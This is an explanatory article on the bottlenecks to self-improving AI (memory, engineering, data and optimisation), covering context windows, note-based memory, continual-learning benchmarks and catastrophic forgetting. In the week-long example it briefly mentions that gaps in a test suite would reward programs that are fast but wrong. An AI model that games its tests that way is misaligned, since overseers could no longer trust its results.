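# The technical bottlenecks to self-improving AI: memory, engineering, data and optimisation

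## What a self-improving system needs, and what it means to understand an obstacle

A self-improving AI system is one whose output makes the system, or its successor, more capable. The idea is older than the language models that now come closest to it. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite would help. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, call that approach impractical in real-world settings. Their systems make a change without first proving that it will help, then run the changed version and measure how well it performs.

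A self-improving system has to keep what it learns. It has to run and rebuild its own training machinery, which is a sizeable engineering problem. It also needs data worth learning from and an efficient way to turn that data into ability. Memory, engineering, data and optimisation are therefore the four places where it can get stuck. Any of them becomes a bottleneck when it is so scarce and so hard to replace that adding more of the others helps little.

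### How present models learn

A large language model is a neural network: a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment (a "token"). Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers inside the network, many billions of them in a large model. Training sets those numbers. The training program runs an example through the network, and a loss function L measures how wrong the prediction was. Calculus then gives the gradient, which records how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

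new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The rule that turns gradients into steps is called the optimiser, and this formula is the simplest optimiser in use.

Developers apply the procedure in two main phases. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of an enormous body of mostly human writing, and in doing so learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the choices behind high scores more likely. The scoring procedure may be a verifier, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics, which checks whether an answer is right. Pretraining needs existing text, while RL needs tasks and a way to score them but can lead a model to solutions that no one has written down.

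Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training, so using the model doesn't change them. The model can still take in new information, but only through its context window, which is the text it can read at once. If a user explains a house style, the model will follow it for the rest of the conversation, but the user will have to explain it again in the next one unless some software saves the instruction and adds it to the context. The model lacks continual learning, which is the ability to learn from a stream of experience while keeping what it learned before, whether in the weights or in stored text.

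### Open-ended learning and self-improvement

Much of the interest in self-improvement comes from the hope of a system that never runs out of things to discover. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines such a system. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, proofs or ways of playing a game, and an observer studies the sequence and tries to predict later artifacts. Here ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E denotes the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold.

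- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict lies ahead.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static illustrates why both novelty and learnability are needed. The observer soon learns the statistics of the static, and after that nothing on the screen is new in any useful sense. If someone keeps switching the set to unrelated random channels, novelty returns, but earlier channels don't help with the next one, so learnability fails. Whether something is novel and learnable also depends on the observer. A stream of aircraft designs is novel to a mouse but incomprehensible. An engineering student can learn from it, while an alien with vast aerospace knowledge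 would understand every design and find none of them new.

No finite run can confirm a claim about an endless sequence, so Hughes and colleagues give each observer a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned games in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. AdA was open-ended for about a month of training, after which the novelty of its behaviour began to level off because both the task space and the network were too limited. A model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended to any observer who can model that dataset, because eventually nothing in it is left to learn. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, however, that developers do retrain models on fresh data, and that a model can recombine ideas in its context window if some outside check identifies which combinations are valid.

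Open-endedness concerns what a system produces, while self-improvement concerns how that output then changes the system. Either can occur without the other. For example, a program that tunes itself to one fixed exam improves itself but then has nothing further to produce. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter definition of self-improvement than the one given above. The definition requires autonomy, meaning that the loop runs without continuing human annotation or correction, and continuity, meaning that each round builds on the results of the last. The loop can include outside components, such as verifiers or teacher models, as long as it is automatic.

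Recursive self-improvement is narrower still, because each gain must also raise the ability to make the next one. The automation of AI research is a separate concept that describes who does the work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls its full form "Recursive AI", meaning an AI that, without human input, conducts the whole cycle of AI research and development and creates markedly more advanced systems.

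Real systems do not fit neatly into these categories. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its games trained its network, the better network played better games, and the cycle repeated until it was stronger than any human player. AlphaZero is best described as self-improving but not recursively so. Each improvement did give it the stronger opponent it needed to keep learning, but the rule that turned games into weight changes stayed as its human designers had written it. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about self-play systems in general. Skill at chess does not help in designing a better learning rule, and AlphaZero automated no AI research. Hughes and colleagues cite its predecessor, AlphaGo, as an example of open-endedness in a narrow domain, because it kept finding strategies that were new to experts and that experts could learn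 from.

Suppose an agent's weights never change, but it keeps a file of notes and edits it after each task. If the notes make it better at the next task, the whole system has improved itself even though the network is unchanged. Whether the improvement is recursive depends on what the notes contain. A list of facts about a customer's database helps with that database, while a better procedure for finding out why attempts fail could help with every later revision, including revisions of the procedure. Zhang and colleagues built something close to this second kind. Their agent is an editable program around a frozen model, and the part of the program that proposes changes can itself be changed. The agent added persistent memory and performance tracking to itself. Agents that had developed on paper review and robotics were still good at producing improved versions when moved to grading mathematics,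 and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that proposes changes. The tasks, the underlying model and the evaluation stayed fixed, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

The hardest case is a laboratory whose model writes most of its code. Some of that code trains the next model, so the model helps make its successor more capable. But people still choose the experiments and interpret the results, so the system lacks the autonomy that Yang and colleagues require and is not "Recursive AI" as Hendrycks and colleagues use the term. We can also tell little about the speed of progress from the share of code the model writes. The next model will arrive sooner if researchers were waiting for code, but it may arrive at about the same time as before if they were waiting for chips to run experiments. Whether such gains can sustain their own acceleration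 depends on how far one input can substitute for another.

### One week of an open-ended learner

It is easier to see where the four obstacles arise in a concrete example of a self-improvement loop. Suppose a company runs a system that makes numerical programs faster, and wants the system to get better at this every week.

On Monday the system receives a slow program and makes several hundred attempts at a faster one. A test suite checks that each new version gives the same answers, and a timer measures its speed. Data is already an obstacle here, because someone or something had to supply a program of the right difficulty. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the scores are all alike and the system learns almost nothing from them. The tests matter just as much, because a gap in them means that training rewards programs that are fast but wrong.

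By Tuesday one attempt has shown that a certain way of laying out data doubles the speed on a particular chip. The lesson exists only in a context window. The agent harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop, can save the lesson to a file, but then somebody has to ensure that the right note comes up among thousands when it is needed. Training can instead write the lesson into the weights, at the risk of damaging older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The memory obstacle therefore takes a different form in the context window, in files and in the weights.

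Retraining takes up Wednesday and Thursday. Large numbers of chips have to exchange gradients and keep going when some of them fail. The copies that serve customers are still running last week's weights, so their attempts come from a model that differs more and more from the one in training. These are engineering problems. The optimisation problem is that an attempt may involve thousands of steps and hours of computing but return only a single score, which doesn't show which steps earned it. How much the model improves for a given amount of computing depends heavily on how well the training method identifies those steps.

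On Friday the company compares the new version with the old on this week's programs and last month's. If the new version does worse on last month's, it has lost some of its earlier ability. A perfect score on this week's may only mean that the tests have become too easy. Yang and colleagues warn that static benchmarks go out of date quickly and that human evaluation does not keep up with a growing system. Over the weekend the engineers, or the system itself, replace the weights on the serving machines. On Monday the system needs a harder program to keep learning.

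Yang and colleagues divide the cycle into data acquisition, data selection, model optimisation and the refinement of answers in use, with automatic evaluation throughout. Their scheme follows the flow of information and has no separate stage for the underlying infrastructure, on which this imaginary company spent much of its week. If the slow program on Monday's list were the company's own training software, speeding it up this week would make next week's retraining faster, and the process would be partly recursive.

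### How large an advance is missing

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sort advances in AI into three sizes. Business-as-usual research and engineering is incremental. A standard breakthrough is on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. A paradigm shift reshapes the field, as pretrained Transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, did. They then ask how large an advance it would take to close each gap between present models and artificial general intelligence (AGI).

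The list of gaps comes from *A Definition of AGI*, which Khoja co-authored with Hendrycks and others. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists derived from a century of test results, and weights them equally at ten points each.

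| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for memory storage come from everyday requests, such as recalling what was on a grocery list, recalling how yesterday's draft of a novel ended, or formatting a balance sheet to the standard discussed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues call a very long context window a "capability contortion", a strength that covers for a weakness, and say it fails to scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

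Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close nearly every gap except long-term memory storage, which they expect to need a standard breakthrough. Their case is strongest where a trend exists. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On long-term memory storage both models scored zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Khoja and Hiscott rely instead on the attention the problem is getting and on remarks by the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought that ideas close to existing ones might be enough. Khoja and Hiscott call this the most uncertain gap. Khoja's personal estimate was a 50% chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

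*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) objects to using human tests on AI because their scoring and interpretation rest on a model fitted to a human population, and outside that population a test may no longer measure what its name suggests. A person who can recite a long list of digits probably has a good memory in other ways too, but the same inference may not hold for a machine. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality and concluded that tests validated on people should not be assumed valid for language models. Those tests concern attitudes, so the finding bears only indirectly on memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) is more directly relevant. It notes that adapting the tests, choosing the weights, setting the conditions on memory and deciding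 how to add up the scores are all still left to discretion.

The total depends heavily on how the ability scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets high scores compensate for a zero, and it recomputes the total for a range of exponents p. If each ability is scored as a fraction s between 0 and 1, the total is the p-th root of the average of sᵖ. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 its 57%. At p = ½ the published scores give about 49%, and as p approaches zero the total also approaches zero, because in that limit a single zero score makes the whole total zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the underlying point. They write that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would still be functionally impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

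These objections weaken the finding on memory less than they weaken the total. A grader can check whether a system recalls yesterday's grocery list without a theory of human intelligence. But what the system includes is still unsettled. A frozen model with a good notes file might well produce the list, and the grader then has to decide whether the notes are part of the system.

There seem to be no newer official scores. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the framework still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still used machine scores from the 2025 table. The coherence paper scores later models, but on different benchmarks, and Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes its own taxonomy, so neither extends the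 series. The 57% describes a model from August 2025, so it isn't a measure of the current state of the art.

### Four tests of understanding

The estimated size of the missing advance is a guess about how hard an obstacle will be to remove, and a poor guide to how well anyone understands it. Engineers know exactly why a signal takes time to travel between two distant data centres, but they cannot eliminate the delay. Conversely, doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. Four tests help to distinguish understanding an obstacle from knowing how to remove it.

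One is an agreed measure. Different groups should get about the same number when they measure the same system, and that number should change when the system gets better or worse. If GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero, we can't tell from the score whether GPT-5 came any closer to succeeding.

Identifying the mechanism is harder. It requires explaining what happens inside the system precisely enough to predict the effect of an intervention. For example, if a network loses an old skill when it learns a new one, the explanation should predict which changes to training would prevent this and which would make no difference. Even an exact description of the symptom is not enough to make these predictions.

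Understanding an obstacle also means being able to predict results outside the range of the data. Fitting past results is not enough, because almost any smooth curve can be made to do that. In AdA, for example, a line fitted to the first weeks of steady novelty would not have predicted the plateau that set in after about a month. Useful formulas, of which scaling laws are the best known, use measurements from small training runs to forecast a much larger run before anyone pays for it.

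The last test is whether anyone has measured the cost and limits of a remedy. Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows expensive, which is a start, but an engineer would also want to know what each additional day of stored experience costs, how far accuracy falls as the text grows, and at what length retraining the model would be cheaper. An obstacle can pass this test without passing the test of mechanism, because engineers may know what a workaround costs and when it fails without knowing why it works until then.

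## Memory outside the weights: long contexts, notes and retrieval

A model with frozen weights can carry experience forward in three ways. The harness can keep the full history in the context window, which the model rereads at each step. The model can write notes during one task and read them at the start of the next. Or the harness can store records outside the model, search them for each new task, and copy the best matches into the context. A full history takes more compute to process and becomes harder to use as it grows, notes leave things out, and a search may miss the relevant record.

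*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a method in which the software saves the model's internal computations instead of text. The model can reload these quickly, but they work only with the model that produced them, and people cannot easily read or correct them.

An agent can carry forward facts, like the notes on a customer's database in the previous section, or skills, such as quickly working out the layout of any unfamiliar database. A single question can check whether the agent remembers a fact, but testing a skill requires trying the agent on databases it has not seen. The survey argues that a memory should be judged by whether it improves later actions, which is much harder to measure than recall. A written procedure is only part of a skill, since the model still has to notice when the procedure applies and carry it out with the abilities it learned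 in training.

### What a long context costs

Nearly all current language models use attention, a calculation that lets each new token draw on the earlier ones. For every token, each layer of the network computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds content. To produce the next token, the model computes a query q, compares it with the key k of every earlier token, and averages the values v, giving most influence to the tokens whose keys match best:

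output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the length of a key. Keys and values don't change once the model has computed them, so the serving software keeps them in memory. Engineers call this the key-value cache, and its size is easy to work out. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads in each layer (a head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side), 128 numbers in each key or value, and 2 bytes for each number. One token then needs

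2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB,

where the 2 at the front counts the key and the value. A million tokens need about 330 GB. A model of this shape has roughly 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB, so the memory of one long conversation can be more than twice the size of the model itself. A server can share the weights among all its users, but each user with a different history needs a separate cache. Time is a cost too. The chips have to read the cache again for every new token, and the number of comparisons needed to take in a text grows with the square of its length.

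One way to reduce these requirements is grouped attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. The calculation already includes this sharing, which is why it uses only 8 heads. With 64 query heads, each with its own keys and values, the model would need about 2.6 TB for a million tokens. Sharing gives the model fewer distinct ways to label each token, but the loss in quality is usually small.

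Sparse attention lets each query attend to only a selected part of the history. If the model selects 2,000 tokens out of a million, it reads 500 times fewer values, though choosing them takes some computation. The cache stays as large as before unless the software discards tokens that seem unimportant, and the model cannot use tokens that were not selected.

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a table S of fixed size. The model adds each new key-value pair to the table, S ← S + kvᵀ, and reads from it with output = Sᵀq. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, the table holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per head however long the text is, which is as much as an ordinary cache needs for 64 tokens. The fixed size can cause interference between stored items, because at most 128 such keys can be perpendicular to one another. Once keys overlap, a query for one item also retrieves traces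 of others. Many designs therefore keep full attention in some layers for exact recall. If 20 of the 80 layers did so, the cache for a million tokens would fall to about 82 GB.

By 2025 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered a model whose context window could accept a million tokens, or about 750,000 English words. Accuracy often drops well before the window is full. According to the survey, it can fall sharply depending on the length of the text, the position of the evidence and the difficulty of the task. It also seems to depend heavily on how much of the text a question draws on. Models are good at finding one stated fact in a very long document, but they have much more trouble working out the current state of something from a long series of tool results that each changed it slightly.

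Failures on long tasks can have causes other than the length of the context. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested a small trained model on chains of dependent steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. The model completed 40.0% of three-step chains, 20.0% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. The paper connects the decline with the growing history and the increasing distance to earlier cues. But a model with a constant 74% chance of getting each step right would complete about 41%, 22% and 5% of such chains. Compounding errors could therefore explain most of the decline, even if a fuller context did not make the model less accurate at each step. Separating the two effects would require testing the same step with both a short and a long history.

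### How errors enter through summaries

When a history becomes too long, the harness can shorten it by compaction. The model summarises the older part, and the harness replaces that part with the summary. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this automatically.

Whoever writes the summary has to decide what to keep before knowing what later steps will need. Suppose the program-optimising agent from the previous section tried a data layout and found that it crashed on one type of chip. A summary might record only that the agent tried several layouts and kept the fastest. If the agent moves to that chip weeks later, it could lose a day trying the same layout again. Summaries can also turn a narrow observation into a general rule, for example when one failed test becomes "this library is unreliable". If the harness has deleted the original record, the agent cannot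 check the rule against it.

Repeated compaction compounds small losses. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, that detail would have a 36% chance of surviving twenty rounds. A harness can guard against this by saving the full log to disk, but the agent then has to detect that something is missing and search for it.

Notes can suffer the same kind of damage when a model keeps rewriting them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, compares notes that a model writes in one pass over all its experience with notes that it updates batch by batch. The experiments cover text-based household tasks, simulated science, shopping, the use of apps and websites, and a stream of visual puzzles with known solutions. Because both sets of notes can draw on the same experience, a difference in performance points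 to the updating process. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of the problem. An agent's reliability can change after deployment even though its weights do not, because it keeps compressing its history, revising its facts and searching a larger store.

### Finding the right record

A store outside the model avoids some of these losses because it can keep the original records. It also takes up far less space than a cache. A million tokens of English need around 4 MB as plain text, compared with 330 GB in the cache of the model described above. An engineer can date, correct or delete a single record without changing the others.

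The difficulty then lies in finding the right record. Many stores use an embedding model, which turns each record into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a task arrives, the software converts it the same way and returns the closest records. But similarity is only a rough guide to usefulness. A note about a crash in a payroll program may contain the insight an agent needs for a weather model, yet share almost no vocabulary with the new task. As the store grows, newer records can also push an old one down the ranking until the search no longer returns it. The agent then behaves as if the record did not exist, which the survey calls "functional forgetting".

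A search can also return a lesson that is correct in one place and harmful in another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured this harm in an agent that repairs programs. The tasks covered nine families of mistakes, such as those at boundaries or in the ordering of results. After each batch, an editing model proposed a new 360-character instruction. The software accepted it only if it improved repairs in the current family and passed checks for losses in earlier families. These checks could not cover families that had yet to appear.

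Cheng and colleagues then changed only which tasks received an instruction, reusing the same accepted instructions, repaired programs and scores. An agent that never updated its memory averaged 0.775 over the sequence. The average fell to 0.713 when every task received the latest accepted instruction from one shared memory, even though every instruction in that memory had passed its tests. It rose to 0.816 when each instruction went only to the task family it came from. In 27 further pairs of runs, in which later learning could develop differently under each design, separate memories for each family beat the shared one by 0.063 and the agent without updates by 0.055.

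Each task came with a label naming its family, which an agent would rarely have in real work. When a search for overlapping words, rather than the label, chose the instruction, performance was 0.026 lower with the same storage capacity. The runs also show little sign of cumulative improvement. All 63 instructions that the agents accepted filled empty slots, so none improved on an earlier instruction for the same family.

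### Whether agents learn from experience

A test of learning has to separate what an agent gained from experience from what it could already do. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does this by running the same system with and without its memory. In one of its six tasks, the agent answers 40 questions about a product-review database whose table names are deliberately obscure. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. An agent that learns the layout early needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other tasks involve disease outbreaks, sales forecasts, radio signals, a codebase and poker.

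The benchmark reports a normalised gain:

gain = (average reward with memory − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

If a system earns 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. A high score without memory does not itself count towards the gain. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times on each task. They compared full history with three alternatives: a notepad that the model rewrites at every turn; ACE, a playbook that the agent updates after each problem; and Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant.

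| Model | Form of memory | Gain (%) | Cost per run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with compaction | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, with compaction | 14.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE playbook | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
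| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4 ± 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 15.2 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. The results for Sonnet support this, but those for other models are less consistent. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as full history at the same cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more from its notepad than from full history, though the difference was within the margin of error. It is safer to conclude that no memory system clearly beat keeping the full history. The sequences were also short, mostly tens of problems, which favours full history because it becomes expensive only in longer sequences.

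Even the best system captured only a quarter of the possible improvement, and the gains were uneven. Sonnet learned clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring but hardly at all in the codebase, poker or the disease studies. A common failure was to form a wrong idea early and keep using it after feedback had contradicted it. Asawa and colleagues also examined separately the first problem after each change in the environment, where only knowledge from before the change can help. The ACE playbook and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no gain on those problems, so their improvement came mainly from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

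The choice of tasks affects what such a test can reveal. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built controlled sequences of coding, deep research and language reasoning tasks, designed so that parts of earlier solutions could be reused. They compared these with ordinary sequences, which don't guarantee that anything can be reused. The ordinary sequences barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled sequences showed clearer differences in how well the designs took in new experience. On ordinary sequences and on tasks held back from learning, memory often helped only slightly and sometimes made performance worse.

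Memory did help consistently in one simulated office. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models through 30 workdays in which rules from earlier sessions still applied, and every form of memory beat having none. But adding a specialised memory system to a harness's built-in memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases, 8 of them in a harness whose notes were already strong. Clear rules that stay in force are probably the easiest material for notes, and much easier than the hidden patterns in the disease studies.

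For recursive self-improvement, memory would matter most in machine-learning research. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents sequences of related modelling problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files between problems, while the other started afresh. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the copies with experience led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and the experienced copy was still ahead for only two of the five agents. Experience helped the agents find good solutions sooner but did not reliably improve their final results.

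That could still be valuable to a laboratory running thousands of such experiments, which could use the saved time to run more. Kimi K3, the agent that saved the most time, reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier, almost a third of the time allowed. The problems may also have had little room for better final answers, since any capable agent can reach a good model of a small dataset in half an hour. Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once, so the differences between individual agents are less certain than the overall pattern. They also compared agents given relevant lessons, lessons from the wrong tasks or no lessons. Relevant lessons changed how the agents began and what they tried, but did not consistently improve the final result.

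The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to ordinary professional work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task has five assignments that build on one another. In one task, the agent looks after the design of a processor core. It first finds out which published fixes affect the team's chip, later adapts and tests them, and finally documents the faults for customers. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and it passes only if its work satisfies every item on a checklist that averages about 27 items.

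Seventeen combinations of harness and model took the exam twice, first with a single attempt at each level, and then with a hint about the type of problem and one chance to revise after a failed attempt. The median improvement was 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, completed 42.2% of levels with one attempt and 47.7% with two. Even with the second attempt, it completed all five levels in only 23.3% of tasks.

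These figures measure professional performance better than they measure learning. An agent might do better on a second attempt even without a hint, and the exam did not compare the agents with copies whose memory was reset before each task. The rate of completed tasks is also low partly because one failure ends a task. Of the tasks on which Claude Opus 5 reached each level, it passed 86% at the first level, 66% at the second, 69% at the third, 85% at the fourth and 70% at the fifth. The pass rate does not decline steadily, although the tasks on which it reached the fifth level are probably the easier ones.

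The grading also adds some uncertainty. The automatic grader agreed with people on 96.9% of checklist items. If its errors were independent, it would agree with people on every item in only about 40% of levels. It would agree more often on whether a level was passed, because one real failure is enough to fail a level, but a single grading mistake could still stop an agent that should have continued.

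The choice of harness made a bigger difference than the second attempt. Given two attempts, the same six models cleared an average of 28.2% of levels with the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% with OpenClaw. The two harnesses differ in much besides memory, so these results don't show how much of the gap comes from better notes.

### Whether context and notes could be enough

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) points out that older research on continual learning assumed that learning happens in a separate training stage, changes the weights and relies on gradients. The survey treats each of these as a choice, and also counts lasting improvements in the harness as learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* goes further and argues that an agent can take in new experience and keep old knowledge without continual changes to its underlying model's weights. Task results would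 improve both the agent's notes and its rules for writing and finding them, so the agent would get better at learning.

Storing memory outside the weights has practical advantages. People can read a note, trace it to its source and remove it if it is wrong, while a bad change to the weights is hard to locate and may damage unrelated abilities. A laboratory can also give a file of notes to its next model. Keeping the full history in context did well on Continual Learning Bench, which suggests that longer windows and better models might produce more learning without any new idea. But a better model does not guarantee more learning. With full history, Claude Opus 4.7 had a gain of 19.5%, compared with 25.4% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

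The main objection to notes is that the model reading them does not change. A note can tell a model which of its abilities to use, but it is less clear that it can supply one the model lacks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested what notes can achieve by comparing eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, change only text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE edits a playbook. Four methods retrain the weights, and the other two use small trained add-ons or temporary updates.

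In one experiment, the model moved from tool use to financial questions and then to biology. GEPA raised the model's financial score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Self-distillation, in which the model's previous version acts as its teacher during retraining, was the only method that finished at or above the starting score on all three subjects. The paper treats this as a reason to change weights. However, GEPA carried a single set of instructions from stage to stage, and a harness could have saved the financial instructions and reloaded them for financial questions. Given the results of Cheng and colleagues, the failure looks more like a problem with using one shared memory than with using notes.

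The evidence on changing facts is also mixed. The model had to learn facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia while retaining the rest. GEPA did best on the new facts, with a final score of 0.24 out of 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning was the only retraining method that avoided this trade-off, though its average improvement was just 1.6 points. None of the eight methods searches an external store, the obvious tool for facts that may change again next month.

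In the email program, an ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The smaller 8-billion-weight model failed every chain longer than one step until its developers retrained it on a stronger model's successful runs, after which it completed the 40.0% mentioned earlier. Perhaps notes would have failed here because the smaller model lacked the underlying ability, but nobody tested this by giving it a playbook.

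The case for changing weights is strongest when weak patterns are spread over many examples. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. With GEPA and ACE, its predictions for later years got worse. With self-distillation, accuracy on later years rose to about 62%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A single report contains almost no usable signal, so there is little for a note to record. GEPA produced generic advice about financial analysis, whereas training can add up thousands of tiny adjustments that nobody could put into words. The 62% may overstate the advantage, because the result comes from one small model and the later measurements cover fewer and fewer future years. Reinforcement learning also did badly because the noisy rewards often reinforced the wrong answer,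 so changing the weights helps with this kind of learning only when the training method can cope with the noise.

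## Memory in the weights: why networks forget and what reduces it

Training can teach a model patterns too subtle for anyone to write down, but it can also damage what the model already knew. Researchers first saw this catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to *Teaching AI to learn* from the news site Transformer, and it still happens in large language models. A model with only two weights can show how it happens.

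The model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results, so its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A consists of one input, (1, 0), whose correct answer is 1. The weights (1, 0) solve it exactly. Task B also has one input, (1, 1), and its correct answer is 0, but the model answers 1. Training on B uses the loss ½(output − target)², whose gradient is the error multiplied by the input:

gradient = (output − target) × (x₁, x₂)

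Both inputs in task B are 1, so every training step lowers both weights by the same amount. The weights move from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), where the output on B is 0 and training stops. On task A, the model now outputs 0.5 instead of 1.

The model could fit both tasks, since weights of (1, −1) give 1 on A and 0 on B. It forgets A because training on B moves the weights along a line that does not pass through that point, and B's loss contains no information about how much the first weight mattered for A.

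The damage also depends on how similar the tasks are. Let φ be the angle between the two inputs, and suppose that one setting of the weights solves both tasks. Once this small model has fully learned B, its error on A is proportional to sin φ × cos φ. The error is zero at 0°, where the tasks are the same and training on B doesn't change the weights, and at 90°, where the inputs are orthogonal and training on B doesn't change the output on A. It is largest at 45°, which is the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1).

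A large network may forget less than its test scores suggest. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen cites experiments in which the early layers still carried information about an old task after performance had dropped. Retraining only the output layers then restored much of the lost ability.

### Replay, penalties and small add-ons

Replay mixes old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight model, returning to task A moves the weights from (0.5, −0.5) to (1, −0.5), and training on B again moves them to (0.75, −0.75). Each further round of A then B halves the remaining distance to (1, −1), so replay approaches the shared solution that training on B alone misses. Replay requires keeping the old data and training on it again. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, object that a model with more experience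 has to rehearse an ever larger collection. Modern models also go through several stages of training, and the results of each need to be preserved.

Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind published in 2017, replaces the old data with a record of which weights mattered. While the model learns task B, the training program minimises

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

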